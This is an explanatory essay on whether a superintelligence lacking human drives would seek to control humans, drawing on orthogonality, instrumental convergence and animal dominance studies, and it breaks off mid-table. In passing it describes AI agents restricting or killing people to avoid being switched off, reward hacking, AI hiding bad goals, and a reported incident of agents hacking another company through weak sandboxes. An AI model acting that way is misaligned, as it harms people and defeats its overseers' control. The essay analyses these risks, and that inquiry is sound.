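# Would a superintelligence without human-like drives treat humans as worth controlling?

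## What does the question ask?

A superintelligence is an agent that far exceeds the best humans in practically every cognitive field, from mathematics to persuasion. An agent is anything that chooses actions in pursuit of goals, such as a person, a wolf or some computer programs. People have speculated about what generally intelligent machines would do to society for as long as AI research has existed, and two expectations recur. One is that a mind so far above ours would want to rule us. The other is that it would notice us about as little as we notice ants. Both rest on assumptions about the machine's goals.

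Nobody has built a superintelligence yet. The Google DeepMind report *From AGI to ASI* (Genewein, Franklin and colleagues, 2026) describes current AI models as superhuman in many respects but not yet general enough to count as human-level. In November 2026, METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models, found that some capabilities were still growing exponentially, but when models designed evaluations for METR's staff, the staff judged none of them useful (Newsroom America, *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks*, 2026). Croxton (2026) reported in *‘I was seriously wrong’* that some experts think superintelligence could arrive as soon as 2027.

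Genewein and colleagues use "superintelligence" to mean a system that would reliably outperform tens of thousands of well-coordinated experts who spend ten years on a single problem, and would finish perhaps ten times sooner. It would still not be all-knowing or all-powerful, because physics and the theory of computation limit every intelligence. It might therefore have a practical need to restrain people, unlike an all-powerful agent, which nobody could obstruct.

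### Intelligence and goals

*On the universal definition of intelligence* (2026) recounts how Shane Legg and Marcus Hutter examined more than 70 definitions of intelligence and looked for what they had in common. They arrived at this definition in *A Collection of Definitions of Intelligence* (2007): "Intelligence measures an agent's ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments." A mathematical form of it averages an agent's score over every task that a computer could in principle set, with simpler tasks counting for more. Those tasks reward every sort of outcome that a program could specify, and an agent scores only by reaching the goal each task sets, whether or not its own goals are admirable.

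In *The Superintelligent Will*, a philosophy paper on the motives of advanced AI, Bostrom (2012) similarly uses "intelligence" to mean skill at prediction, planning and finding means to ends. This definition requires neither kindness nor ambition, so a burglar who plans a flawless break-in and a surgeon who plans a flawless operation are both intelligent in this sense.

A final goal is something an agent values for its own sake, and an instrumental goal is something it pursues because that helps it reach a final goal. Suppose a woman spends her Sunday on a tax return to avoid a fine, which would reduce the money she is saving to visit her sister. Seeing her sister is her final goal, and filing the return, avoiding the fine and saving money are instrumental goals. If the government abolished tax returns, she would no longer care about filing one, but she would still want to see her sister.

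Some goals are of both kinds. Most people value staying alive for its own sake, and they also need to stay alive to achieve their other goals. Bostrom points out that an artificial agent could value staying alive only because it helps the agent achieve its other goals.

### Human-like drives

Human-like drives are the motives that evolution gave our species, such as fear of death, a wish for status or care for offspring. If people with a certain motive left more surviving children than others did, and the children inherited the motive, it spread by natural selection over the generations until nearly everyone had it.

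Pick, Ko and colleagues (2022), in *Fundamental social motives measured across forty-two cultures in two waves*, list seven such motives and tie each to a recurring problem our ancestors faced. Murder and assault were far more common than they are now, which would have favoured people who protected themselves. Infections killed a large share of infants, so people came to avoid disease. Hardly anyone could find enough food alone, so wanting allies was an advantage. Those who won respect in their group probably got better access to resources and mates, so people came to want status. The remaining motives are finding a mate, keeping one and caring for kin.

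The team gave a questionnaire on these motives to 15,915 people in 42 countries, with items such as whether it mattered to them that others respected their rank. The researchers recruited people they could conveniently reach, many of them through universities and paid online panels. A questionnaire can't show where a motive came from, and the study assumes the evolutionary account.

Someone who craves respect, though, usually craves it for its own sake, with no thought of descendants. *Psychometric Analysis of a Postulated Set of Evolved Human Motives* identifies 15 kinds of end-state that evolved motives aim at, including recognition of status, eating nutritious food and knowing where predators lie in wait. Several of these help survival or reproduction only indirectly. Respect was a means to reproduction that became a final goal for people, and a mind with a different history has no obvious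 reason to share that goal.

### The bug-eyed monster

People who try to predict a superintelligence use brains that evolved to predict other people. Yudkowsky (2006), in a chapter of *Global Catastrophic Risks*, argues that every powerful intelligence our ancestors met was a fellow human, so they could rely on empathy, imagining what they would do in the other's place. This fails when the other mind is not much like one's own, and the usual result is anthropomorphism, the habit of expecting human properties in things that aren't human.

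Yudkowsky's illustration comes from the covers of old pulp science fiction magazines, on which a bug-eyed monster carries off a woman in a torn dress. Why would a giant insect, with an evolutionary history of its own, desire a human woman? The artist probably never asked. To him the woman was simply attractive, as if attractiveness belonged to her in the way her height did, a comparison that Yudkowsky draws in a separate essay, *Mind Projection Fallacy*. (The essay's title is a term from E. T. Jaynes, a theorist of probability, for mistaking a feature of one's own mind for a feature of the world.)

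People can repeat the error even after it is pointed out. Yudkowsky imagines the artist replying that the monster, once it had met some human women, would notice how much nicer soft skin is than shell and re-engineer itself to prefer skin. But a creature that likes shells has no reason to want to like skin, so the reply still assumes a human preference. It is easy to make the same mistake about power by granting that an AI might begin with no interest in ruling anyone, then assuming that it would surely develop one.

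People anthropomorphise even when doing so contradicts their stated beliefs. Yudkowsky cites a 1996 study by Barrett and Keil, whose subjects firmly said that God could be in many places at once. But when they retold stories about God or answered questions about them, they described a being who was in one place and did one thing at a time. Another group heard the same stories with God replaced by Uncomp, a superintelligent computer with sensors on every square centimetre of the earth. They anthropomorphised Uncomp too, although less than the first group did God.

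*Anthropomorphism and Mechanomorphism*, from the online companion to a 2025 book by Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, describes the opposite mistake, thinking of an AI as a "mere machine" that must plod on blindly like a runaway lawnmower. In 1996, for example, the computer Deep Blue surprised Garry Kasparov, then the world's best chess player, by offering a pawn in a way he had thought no computer would. Deep Blue had no passion for chess and no wish to prove itself. A human player without those motives would get nowhere, but the program found strong moves by searching for them, and it won the rematch against Kasparov a year later.

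Yudkowsky and Soares believe that superintelligent AI would probably wipe out humanity. But even they reject the idea that AIs would turn on people out of resentment at unpaid work, because it assumes a human emotion without any reason to expect it in an AI.

### The space of possible minds

Bostrom argues that human intuition is a poor guide to nonhuman minds. He imagines a space of all possible minds, with similar minds close together, where all human minds form one small cluster. Hannah Arendt, the political philosopher, and Benny Hill, the television comedian, may seem very different, but only because we compare people with other people. Their brains had the same layered cortex, the same types of neuron and the same neurotransmitters. Yudkowsky draws a similar map, on which a tiny circle contains all humans, a slightly larger one contains all biological life, and minds in general take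 up everything else.

One counterexample is enough to disprove the claim that every possible superintelligence would want to rule, or the claim that none would.

But the picture shows only which minds are possible, not which ones engineers will build. Developers train today's models on huge amounts of human writing, and Genewein and colleagues note that this seems to give the models at least some ability to reason with human concepts. It is much less clear that the models also acquire human motives, since a model could understand envy without being envious.

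### Stranger than an alien

An extraterrestrial would at least have natural selection in common with us. Bostrom would not be very surprised if it had motives related to food, air, temperature, injury, predators or offspring. If it came from a social species, it might also feel loyalty to its group or resent those who take without giving.

An AI need not care about any of this. Bostrom imagines one whose only final goal is to count the grains of sand on Boracay, an island in the Philippines. Another might want to calculate the decimal places of pi for ever, and a third to maximise the number of paperclips in all the space and time it could ever affect. Each would be an indifferent agent, meaning that its final goals give no weight, for or against, to what happens to people.

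The problems that gave rise to human drives may not arise for such an agent either. It doesn't compete for mates or lose infants to disease. Genewein and colleagues observe that people can copy a digital mind exactly, including its memories, or pause it and resume it later on another machine. An agent with a perfect backup might lose almost nothing by "dying".

Bostrom also says that goals like these would be easier to build into an AI than human-like values. That is plausible if engineers write the goal down themselves, since a few lines of code can specify the digits of pi and nobody has a specification of human values. The claim applies less well to current models, which get their dispositions from training. But the examples are useful even if nobody ever builds a sand-counter. The agents in them have no human motives, so whatever they do to people has to come from their goals, intelligence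 and circumstances.

### Five ways to treat a weaker being

A superintelligence could treat humans in at least five ways, and people treat animals in all of these ways.

| Relation | What the stronger agent does | As a final goal | As an instrumental goal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Control | Limits what the weaker one is able to do | Someone enjoys making a dog obey | A farmer fences in cattle to save the barley |
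| Remove | Kills it or drives it away | Someone hates snakes and wants them gone | A roofer destroys a wasps' nest to reach the tiles |
| Use | Draws on its body, labour or possessions | A rider loves riding | A farmer yokes oxen to plough a field |
| Ignore | Does nothing aimed at it | A hermit believes in leaving wild creatures be | A commuter doesn't look out for ants, because looking takes time |
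| Care for | Protects it or helps it to do well | An owner loves an old dog | A shepherd treats a sick ewe for the sake of her wool |

The relations overlap. A shepherd may fence, shear and doctor the same flock. Control needn't be hostile. Parents who lock the medicine cabinet limit what a child can do because they care about the child. Being ignored doesn't make anyone safe, since the commuter harms the ants without paying them any attention.

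Calling humans "worth controlling" can mean that an agent values control over them in itself, or that control would serve its other goals enough to justify the effort and resources. The difference matters a lot for predicting what the agent will do. Suppose a farmer fences in his cattle to protect his barley. He has no more use for the fence after the harvest, and might never have built it if barley were cheap or fencing expensive. A farmer who likes to see animals penned will keep the fence up all year, but the cattle inside can't tell which kind of farmer they have.

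The question is partly about what the agent would want and partly about what it would have reason to do. According to the orthogonality thesis, an agent could have almost any final goal, however intelligent or unintelligent it is, so a wish to control humans is one of many possible goals. The instrumental convergence thesis holds that agents with very different final goals will tend to pursue some of the same instrumental goals, and restricting humans could serve one of these even if the agent has no wish to control anyone. For example, an agent that only wants to calculate digits of pi runs on computers that people own and can switch off, so restricting those people could help it keep calculating.

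## Does intelligence determine what an agent values?

If the orthogonality thesis is true, someone who knew that a superintelligence existed, but not who built it or why, could infer very little about its final goals. They could infer more if great intelligence always brought kindness, or always brought ambition.

"Orthogonal" means at right angles. Bostrom, who named the orthogonality thesis, pictures a graph with intelligence on one axis and final goals on the other, where each point represents a possible agent. He argues that almost any level of intelligence can be combined with almost any final goal, because an agent can search for good plans for any goal.

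Some combinations of intelligence and goals may be impossible or short-lived. A very simple system might not have enough memory to hold a complicated goal. A goal also has to influence an agent's decisions to count as its goal, which may take some processing power. A thermostat with a moral rule engraved on its case doesn't have the goal of following that rule. And an agent that strongly wants to be stupid, and can modify itself, won't stay intelligent for long.

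Armstrong, in *General purpose intelligence*, a longer defence of the thesis, admits that the thesis is literally false because of cases like these. He sets aside goals that refer to the agent's own intelligence, and goals so complicated that the agent would need twenty years to check what it wanted. He then claims that highly intelligent agents can exist with more or less any other final goal. None of the exceptions involves morality or people, so his claim allows for both a superintelligence that wants to rule humans and one that has no interest in them.

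### If Hume was wrong

David Hume, the eighteenth-century Scottish philosopher, thought that beliefs alone can't move anyone to act. A woman who believes her bus leaves at six will hurry only if she also wants to catch it. If Hume was right, a superintelligence could learn every fact, including any facts about good and evil, and still want only paperclips. The Oxford University Press essay *What might superintelligences value?* contrasts this with the view of Immanuel Kant's followers that some things are worth wanting and others aren't. They think that learning more should change a rational being's desires, and that rational beings should end up wanting the same things.

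Philosophers still disagree about Hume's view that beliefs alone cannot motivate action. Bostrom argues that even if Hume was wrong, it could still be true that almost any level of intelligence can be combined with almost any goal. If believing that stealing is wrong gives everyone who believes it some motive not to steal, a stronger desire could always outweigh that motive. A starving man, for example, can feel that it is wrong to take a loaf and take it anyway.

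Alternatively, an agent might be extremely intelligent without having the beliefs that would motivate it. A machine could predict exactly which acts people will call cruel without believing that cruelty is wrong. Or its mind might be so alien that nothing in it corresponds to a belief or a desire. Natural selection produced the eye without believing or wanting anything, and perhaps a machine could find brilliant plans by a process just as unlike human thought. If engineers could direct that process at any goal, the machine's intelligence wouldn't determine its goals, even if human beliefs can create human desires.

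One might object that an agent with a pointless goal can't be fully rational. The philosopher Derek Parfit imagined a man with Future-Tuesday-Indifference, who cares about pain in the normal way except when it will happen on a future Tuesday. On Monday he would choose agony the next day over a slight ache on Wednesday, but when Tuesday comes he minds the agony as much as anyone would. The man has no false beliefs, yet Parfit thought his preference was irrational. If he was right, reason limits what an agent can sensibly want.

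Bostrom takes no side on whether Parfit was right. Even if the man in Parfit's example is irrational, he might still be an excellent planner, and so count as intelligent in the sense the thesis uses. Predicting what a machine will do requires knowing what it can do, whether or not it is rational.

Petersen (2016), in *Superintelligence as superethical*, doubts that the man would plan well. He borrows an example from the philosopher Sharon Street, in which Hortense books painful surgery for a Tuesday to save a little money on anaesthetic. She knows she will be horrified when the day arrives and will cancel, so she has to hire thugs to drag her to the hospital, and her Tuesday self will know every detail of the plot. This is hard to call good planning. But Hortense's trouble arises because her desires change from day to day, and a paperclip maximiser's do not.

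### From AIXI to machines that people could build

Armstrong's defence avoids the dispute between Hume and Kant. He begins with an ideal agent that could never exist and then makes it more realistic in stages.

The ideal agent is AIXI, which the computer scientist Marcus Hutter defined mathematically. AIXI receives observations and numerical rewards, and tries to collect as much reward as possible. It considers every computer program that could have produced what it has observed. A program *n* bits long gets a weight of 2⁻ⁿ, so each extra bit halves the weight and simpler explanations count for more. For each plan, AIXI calculates the reward it would get if each program were the true description of the world, multiplies that reward by the program's weight and adds up the results. It then follows the plan with the highest total.

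The source of the reward is a separate matter. If a designer gives rewards for paperclips instead of poems, AIXI predicts and plans by the same method as before, so the highest possible intelligence can go with any goal that someone can measure. (No computer could actually run AIXI, because no finite calculation gives its answer.)

A reward isn't quite the same as a goal, though. Petersen points out that if a machine gets its reward whenever a camera shows a big pile of paperclips, it may learn to stare at photographs of paperclips. Armstrong imagines another ideal agent that doesn't depend on rewards. A supercomputer outside the universe calculates the future from the laws of physics and advises an obedient agent inside the universe on how to reach its goal.

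Armstrong then turns to agents that could exist in the real world. He imagines asking an AIXI-like designer to invent a machine that pursues some goal, G, with a realistic amount of computing power. If the designer could succeed, such a machine is possible, even though the designer itself couldn't exist. Anyone who disagrees has to believe that, for some goal G, evolution could never produce an efficient agent with that goal, and people couldn't build one in a million years, even with vast resources and every reason to try. Because a society is also a system that pursues goals, they must also believe that a rich society devoted to G would fail to achieve it. Armstrong finds these claims extraordinarily strong.

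But a machine can be possible in theory even if no one is able to build it. Armstrong therefore turns to AI of roughly human ability and assumes that people can build it by some method. Some designs would contain a utility function, a formula that scores outcomes, and engineers could replace one formula with another. For designs without one, he starts from the range of human motives, from those of religious saints to those of serial killers. If even one person has ever had a given goal, a machine modelled on that person could have it too.

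He extends the range of possible goals by turning instrumental goals into final ones. People threatened with a gun will solve equations, walk dogs or bomb villages, and the threat doesn't make them less intelligent. An engineer could build a machine that works the same way, with a simple part that measures progress towards goal G and punishes a clever part for falling short. The machine as a whole would then pursue G.

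Armstrong thinks the thesis is most vulnerable at the last stage, when machines become superhuman. An AI's goals might change as it gets smarter, until every superintelligence has one of a small set of goals, a claim he calls "convergence". For convergence to be true, people who want to build a superintelligence with goal G must fail for almost every G, even if they foresee the problem and do everything they can to prevent it. The claim also seems odd when applied to particular machines, and Armstrong quotes an online commentator who asked how good a chess computer would have to get before it started feeding the hungry.

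Convergence would also rule out an oracle, a superintelligence that just answers questions accurately. If people had one, they could connect it to an ordinary AI with goal G. The AI would ask the oracle which action best served G and then take that action, so the pair would behave like a superintelligence with goal G. A believer in convergence could accept that oracles are impossible, arguing that any machine clever enough to be one would care who was asking and why. Armstrong says he has made the thesis more likely for machines that people could build, but hasn't proved it. His case is also weaker against the more modest claim that superintelligences can't have certain large categories of goals.

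### Would a superintelligence discover what is right?

Moral realists believe that some moral claims are true whatever anyone thinks, much as 17 is prime. A superintelligence might discover these truths and act on them. In *Challenges to the Omohundro–Bostrom framework for AI motivations*, the mathematician Olle Häggström (2018) tested the orthogonality thesis against this objection and others, and found the criticisms "far from conclusive". In *AI, orthogonality and the Müller-Cannon instrumental vs general intelligence distinction*, Häggström (2021) argued that the objection requires that moral truths exist, that every sufficiently intelligent agent can learn them, and that learning them makes the agent act on them. He calls this combination the "Moral Realism Tall Order" and is sceptical of it.

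Moral internalism is the view that moral judgement and motivation are linked. Dung, in *Is superintelligence necessarily moral?*, cites a 2020 survey in which about 65% of specialists in metaethics (the study of what morality is) accepted or leaned towards moral realism, but only 41% internalism. If the two views were unrelated, about 27% would hold both. Dung thinks realists are especially likely to reject internalism, so the true figure is probably lower.

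Even if internalism is true, a superintelligence might not behave well. Dung considers amoralists, such as a professor who writes excellent papers on ethics but feels no pull to be good. Internalists don't usually deny that such people could exist. They say that when the professor calls something wrong, it isn't a sincere moral judgement, perhaps because the professor doesn't mean the word. They could say the same of a superintelligence that called killing wrong and then turned everyone into paperclips, but calling its judgement insincere wouldn't prevent the killing.

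I find this convincing only against internalism as a doctrine about what counts as a moral judgement.

The orthogonality thesis doesn't by itself refute a Kantian who thinks that moral reasons move anyone who thinks clearly enough. The reply to that Kantian depends on Bostrom's point that a machine could plan superbly and still lack whatever faculty grasps moral truths. The Oxford University Press essay similarly allows that a machine could be extremely good at getting what it wants without being rational in Kant's sense.

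A superintelligence that acted on moral truth might still not favour humans. Häggström recalls Bostrom's argument in his 2014 book *Superintelligence* that if pleasure were the only good, a perfectly moral superintelligence would have reason to convert all the matter it could reach into whatever produces the most pleasure per kilogram. Human brains are nowhere near the best material for this, though Bostrom suggested sparing the Milky Way for humans. The Oxford University Press essay describes a scenario in which superintelligences discover a cosmic purpose where people don't matter, and reluctantly set them aside.

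Petersen gives a different argument from intelligence to ethics, one that doesn't need moral facts. He starts with the fact that ordinary goals are vague. A machine whose goal is to maximise paperclips would have to decide whether staples count, whether a clip 20 nanometres long counts, and whether a clip counts if it can never hold paper because all the paper has become clips. Programmers can't answer every such question in advance, so the machine has to learn what its goal is. It would do this by adjusting its beliefs and its possible goals until they cohere.

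A coherent agent has to cooperate with its future selves. But software is easy to copy and alter, so for a machine there is no sharp line between a future self and a descendant. Petersen thinks the same reasoning would lead the machine to cooperate with the people who designed it and, through them, with everyone else. It would then look for a goal that fits with everyone's goals, which he thinks is more or less what ethical reasoning is. For example, a machine designed to make paperclips would realise that people want them to hold paper.

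The backward step seems weak. An agent has a reason to make its successors share its goals, because they will then help achieve those goals, but it has no similar reason to adopt its makers' goals. A daughter may fully understand why her parents wanted her to be a dentist and still not want to be one. Petersen also concedes that a machine with a simple goal, such as making clips of one exact alloy, shape and size, might have nothing to learn. He puts the chance that superintelligences will automatically be ethical at about 30%.

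### Do intelligence and morality develop together?

Even if intelligence doesn't guarantee morality, the two might usually go together. Dung's summary of *Is Superintelligence Necessarily Moral?* cites the computer scientist Scott Aaronson's observation that very few great scientists supported the Nazis, while much of the German public did. Perhaps the scientists' intelligence helped them see what was wrong. But many of those who fled were Jewish and needed no special insight to oppose Hitler. Armstrong also lists counterexamples, including the Nobel Prize-winning physicist Philipp Lenard, who was a committed Nazi, and Shirō Ishii, who ran Japan's biological warfare programme.

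In a more careful argument, which Dung discusses, the philosopher Peter Railton points to evidence that psychopaths have cognitive as well as moral deficits. He suggests that learning to respond to evidence and learning to respond to moral considerations may have a common root. If so, engineers might find it hard to remove an AI's moral sensitivity without damaging its ability to solve problems.

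Dung answers that this concerns moral understanding, while the thesis is about final goals. A superintelligence might give better ethical advice than any human but have no desire to follow it. It might also be able to reconsider its goals but have no motive to change them. His example is a footballer who wants his team to win. If he stopped wanting that, he might join the other side, so the change would be a bad idea by the standard of his present goal.

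Dung says that refuting the thesis would require showing that an agent needs particular goals to learn particular skills. He thinks current methods suggest the opposite. In reinforcement learning, which developers use in training most advanced systems, a program learns to maximise a reward that the developers specify, and it can become excellent at collecting almost any reward. Some game-playing programs have learned to circle endlessly because that scored points. But a video game is much simpler than the world, and Dung leaves open whether training on just any reward could produce the broad abilities of a superintelligence.

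### Two meanings of "intelligence"

Müller and Cannon (2021) argue in *Existential risk from AI and orthogonality* that the standard argument for AI risk uses "intelligence" in two senses. The claim that a superintelligence would escape human control refers to general intelligence, which includes every human ability, while the claim that any intelligence can go with any goal refers to instrumental intelligence, the ability to achieve a given goal. Humans can consider whether their goals are good, so a machine that surpasses humans at everything should be able to do this too.

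Müller and Cannon imagine a superintelligent Go program. People who fear such a machine expect it to realise that it can't win if someone switches it off, and that killing all humans would improve its chances. Yet they assume it will never realise that some things matter more than winning at Go. This limit seems arbitrary to Müller and Cannon, who see no reason why a program that can think about electricity supplies and murder couldn't also think about what matters.

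Häggström replies that the program can consider any thought a human can, but needn't agree with it. Greater intelligence makes an agent less likely to believe that the moon is made of green cheese, because that is false. For an agent that values only Go victories, "killing all humans has negative utility" is also false if "utility" means what the agent values and killing them wouldn't make it lose any games. If "utility" means pleasure minus suffering, the program can agree that killing all humans would reduce utility and kill them anyway, because it doesn't care about utility in that sense.

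Häggström also considers a paperclip maximiser that evaluates whether to preserve ecosystems instead. It would compare the two goals by the number of paperclips each would produce. Switching would usually mean fewer paperclips, so it wouldn't switch. The evolutionary biologist Patrik Lindenfors asked him why the machine couldn't recognise that preserving ecosystems was better by some more fundamental measure. Häggström answered that a machine that did this would never have had paperclips as its final goal. Its real goal would have been to make paperclips until it found something worthier to do.

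This answer is partly circular, as Häggström admits. It assumes that an intelligent agent can have a fixed final goal, which believers in the Tall Order deny. People seem to change their deepest goals after reflection. Dung suggests that human final goals may actually be basic drives, such as those for food and oxygen, which nobody reasons their way out of, or that humans and AIs may differ in this respect. *Superintelligence as Moral Philosopher* also raises the possibility that a superintelligence might adopt several conflicting goals and be unable to act.

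Häggström describes one case in which the paperclip maximiser would change its goal. A more powerful AI captures it and orders it to start caring about ecosystems. The captor will destroy the machine and every paperclip in reach if it refuses, but will build and maintain a heap of 10¹⁷ paperclips if it obeys. The machine rewrites its goal because doing so will lead to more paperclips.

In such a world, a very intelligent paperclip maximiser wouldn't remain one. Miller, Yampolskiy and Häggström therefore separate two versions of the orthogonality thesis in *An AGI Modifying Its Utility Function in Violation of the Orthogonality Thesis* (2020). In the strong version, almost any goal can go with almost any level of intelligence in every environment. In the weak version, each pairing need only be possible in some environment. Häggström adds in *New AI paper with James Miller and Roman Yampolskiy*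 (2020) that AIs in fierce competition might, without any moral insight, converge on nearly the same goals, the ones that work best in bargaining, threats and promises.

### Does intelligence need values?

Heylighen (2026) argues in *The Evolutionary Origin of Values* that real intelligence can't be separated from values. In animals the two evolved together. A bitter taste signals that a berry may be poisonous and makes the animal spit it out, so the same sensation is both a prediction and a preference. Values also direct an animal's attention, and without them it would have far too much to think about.

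Heylighen illustrates this with chess. With about 30 possible moves at each of 60 turns, there are 30⁶⁰, or roughly 4 × 10⁸⁸, sequences, more than the number of particles in the universe. The real world offers far more possibilities. A machine that tried to judge all of them by their effect on paperclip production would never get anything done. According to Heylighen, language models avoid this problem because they pick up human values along with human knowledge from the texts they learn from, so the thesis doesn't apply to them.

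Heylighen is surely right that an intelligent agent needs some way to ignore what doesn't matter, but what matters depends on the goal. Chess programs beat the best humans without examining 10⁸⁸ sequences of moves, because they estimate how promising a position is and spend little time on bad ones. Those estimates are full of values in his sense, but those values all concern chess. A paperclip maximiser would need a much richer set of shortcuts, and some might resemble human values, such as a preference for keeping tools in good repair. It isn't clear why they would have to include concern for people. His argument is more persuasive as a reason to expect humanlike values in some kinds of AI than as a proof that every intelligence must have them.

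### Possible and likely

The orthogonality thesis is a claim about which combinations of intelligence and final goal are possible, and we can infer almost nothing from it about which are likely. Bostrom says in a footnote that most combinations are logically possible under the thesis, but that it doesn't follow that giving a superintelligence a chosen goal would be easy. Häggström likewise describes the theory as predicting what might plausibly happen, not what will.

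Nobody will choose a superintelligence's goal at random, so we can't estimate how likely it is to care about humans by counting possible goals. Very few possible goals involve any concern for humans, so a random one would almost certainly make the superintelligence indifferent to them. Armstrong instead expects that a particular team will build the first such AI, using particular methods and aiming at a small range of goals. The team may fail to give the AI a goal in that range, but that doesn't mean every other possible goal is equally likely.

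*Instrumental convergence and power-seeking* (2026) accepts that an AI's goals may carry over imperfectly from training to new situations, but argues that no known example comes close to the failure a catastrophe would require. Many examples involve very simple systems, such as one that collected keys and ignored the chests, and any current language model could explain why that was a mistake. But Dung's distinction applies here too, since a model could explain the mistake without being motivated to avoid it. The 2026 paper also acknowledges that an AI with bad goals might have reason to hide them, which would make a shortage of examples less reassuring.

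Häggström suggests thinking of an agent's goal as a point that may move as the agent reflects. The point could settle almost anywhere if the orthogonality thesis is right, but only at the true morality if the Tall Order is right. There might also be a moderate number of places where it could settle, in which case the agent's final goal would depend on its initial one. Nobody knows which of these pictures is correct, and an agent might do little reflecting anyway.

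The thesis therefore supports the claim that a superintelligence with no concern for humans is possible, but not that one is likely. Even so, *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?* (2025) points out that training a very capable AI doesn't guarantee that it will value human welfare or dislike having power. To judge how likely an AI is to lack concern for humans, we would need to know how people will build it and how their methods will affect its goals.

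## Does intelligence bring a wish to dominate?

If almost any level of intelligence can be combined with almost any final goal, a superintelligence could want to rule people. Many people go further and expect that any mind that intelligent would want to. Dominance here means power over others that an agent wants for its own sake, as some people want to be the boss even when the job pays no better.

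In *Don't Fear the Terminator*, published in Scientific American in 2019, the neuroscientist Anthony Zador and the computer scientist Yann LeCun argue that intelligence does not bring a wish to dominate. They think we tend to assume it does because our ancestors were often violent primates whose intelligence helped them rise in the group and reproduce. They compare intelligence to a ram's horns, which the ram uses to fight for rank but which don't make it want to fight. Natural selection put the goals of surviving and reproducing into the nervous systems of even the simplest animals. AI systems never went through natural selection, so Zador and LeCun think these systems' intelligence can serve whatever goals people set.

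The psychologist Steven Pinker makes much the same argument in *Tech Prophecy and the Underappreciated Causal Power of Ideas*. He thinks people confuse intelligence with motivation when they conclude that a more intelligent machine would domesticate or exterminate humans, as humans did with less intelligent animals. In humans, reasoning "comes bundled with goals such as dominating rivals and amassing resources" because our brains evolved through competition. Pinker sees no reason to expect a machine's intelligence to come with the same goals.

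This is a good argument against the claim that intelligence by itself produces a wish to dominate. Zador and LeCun go further and conclude that AI won't have the wish, which doesn't follow. Evolution gave animals a survival instinct, but something that didn't evolve could have one for another reason. A developer might reward a program for beating its rivals until it valued beating them, or a model might acquire a desire for power from the human writing it learned from.

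The computer scientist Stuart Russell replied to LeCun that even an AI with no desire for power might restrict people in order to finish its work. Commenters on *Scott Aaronson and Steven Pinker Debate AI Scaling* raised a similar objection to Pinker, who had mocked the idea of a tool developing "an alpha-male lust for domination".

LeCun has also compared future AI to a politician's staff, who are often smarter than their boss but mostly don't want the boss's job. Some staff do want it, though, and the comparison describes what he hopes engineers will build without explaining how they would build it.

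### LeCun's position in 2026

LeCun is no more worried now than he was in 2019. Forlini (2026), in *AI 'godfather' Yann LeCun has 'zero concerns' about human extinction*, asked him about a series of incidents with rogue AI agents, including one in July when OpenAI's agents hacked the AI company Hugging Face. LeCun said the agents were "doing exactly what they've been asked to do" and blamed badly designed sandboxes, the closed environments meant to contain them. 박 (2026), in the Korean-language article *얀 르쿤 "AI 인류 지배는 공상과학"…개발 속도조절론에 반박*, reported that LeCun called an AI takeover science fiction at an event in Seoul on 12 October. LeCun said current AI isn't smart enough to control humanity, and that progress is too gradual for an AI with superhuman powers to appear suddenly.

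These are mostly claims about ability and engineering, and we can infer little from the limits of current AI about what a superintelligence would want. If LeCun is right about the July incident, the agents broke into another company's systems without any wish to dominate it, which makes the absence of bad motives less reassuring.

### Hierarchies in other animals

Animals don't need much intelligence to behave as if they wanted to dominate. Hens form hierarchies (the term "pecking order" comes from studies of them in the 1920s), and even crayfish fight for rank. If intelligence produced the wish to dominate, we might expect hierarchies mainly among clever animals. Nobody knows, though, whether a crayfish wants to be on top in anything like the way a person does.

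Clever animals that don't compete for rank are harder to find, but Zador and LeCun suggest elephants and orangutans. They report that female Asian elephants live in close, cooperative groups without clear hierarchies, while the males often fight for dominance because only the strongest get to mate. Orangutans live mostly alone, and the females don't seek dominance, though males occasionally fight over them. Zador and LeCun conclude that dominance-seeking has more to do with testosterone than with intelligence, but their essay gives no hormone measurements.

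Orangutans aren't a clean counterexample to the idea that intelligence brings a wish to dominate. *Flanged males have higher reproductive success in a completely wild orangutan population* ranks the males in a dominance hierarchy, based on observations from 2008 to 2019. (Flanged males are the ones with large cheek pads.) Orangutans have fewer occasions to compete because they live solitary lives, but the males do compete when they meet.

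Other great apes have clear hierarchies. At Gombe in Tanzania, chimpanzees acknowledge superiors with a call known as a pant-grunt. *Chimpanzee females queue but males compete for social status* reports that females mostly wait their turn for higher rank while males fight for it, based on records of these calls from 1969 to 2013 for females and from 1978 to 2011 for males. *Risk-taking incentives predict aggression heuristics in female gorillas* describes highly stable hierarchies among 31 adult females in five groups, which the researchers determined by observing who made way for whom.

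The gorilla study also found that aggression is a poor guide to rank. On average, 42% of aggressive acts went from a lower-ranking female to a higher-ranking one. When one female displaced another, the lower-ranking female displaced the higher-ranking one only 16% of the time.

*Rates of agonism among female primates* compares how often females of different species quarrel. In some populations each female quarreled once every few days, and in others several times an hour. The lowest rates were all in lemurs and some monkeys of the Americas, while apes and the family that includes baboons and macaques had relatively high rates. Group size explained the differences better than diet did, and a crowded animal may quarrel often without caring much about rank, so the pattern may not show that smarter primates are more domineering.

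Comparing the sexes within a species is more informative than comparing species. Male chimpanzees aren't known to be much smarter than females, yet the two sexes gain status in different ways. The same is true of elephants and orangutans, if Zador and LeCun describe them correctly. Something other than intelligence must explain most of the difference in how males and females gain status.

### Do smarter people treat weaker beings better?

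Some people hope that greater intelligence instead makes an agent gentler towards those in its power. Humans' treatment of animals is a natural place to look for evidence, because humans have more power over animals than over almost anyone else.

*IQ in childhood and vegetarianism in adulthood* (Gale, Deary and colleagues, 2007) used data on 8,170 people from a study that follows people born in Great Britain during one week of April 1970. They took mental tests at age 10 and answered questions about their diet at 30. Of these, 366 said they were vegetarian, although 123 of them ate fish or chicken.

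Each additional 15 points of childhood IQ multiplied the odds of being vegetarian by 1.38 (95% confidence interval 1.24 to 1.53). After the researchers adjusted for sex, social class and qualifications, the figure fell to 1.20 (1.06 to 1.36). This adjusted effect is small. If 4.5% of a group were vegetarian, as in the study, about 5.3% of an otherwise similar group with IQs 15 points higher would be vegetarian.

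The researchers didn't know why people had given up meat. They suggested that more intelligent people might see a vegetarian diet as healthier, in which case the finding would be weak evidence about kindness. The nine vegans had an average childhood IQ of 95, almost 10 points below the other vegetarians, but nine people are too few to show much. Even among participants with a higher degree or an equivalent qualification, only 31 of 306 were vegetarian.

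In *The Moral Standing of Animals*, Caviola, Everett and Faber (2018) measured speciesism, which means giving individuals different moral worth because of their species. They asked people how far they agreed with six statements, such as "Morally, animals always count for less than humans." In one of the paper's five studies, 242 Americans completed this scale online along with other questionnaires.

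| Trait | Correlation with speciesism |
|---|---|
| Support for hierarchy among human groups | 0.42 |
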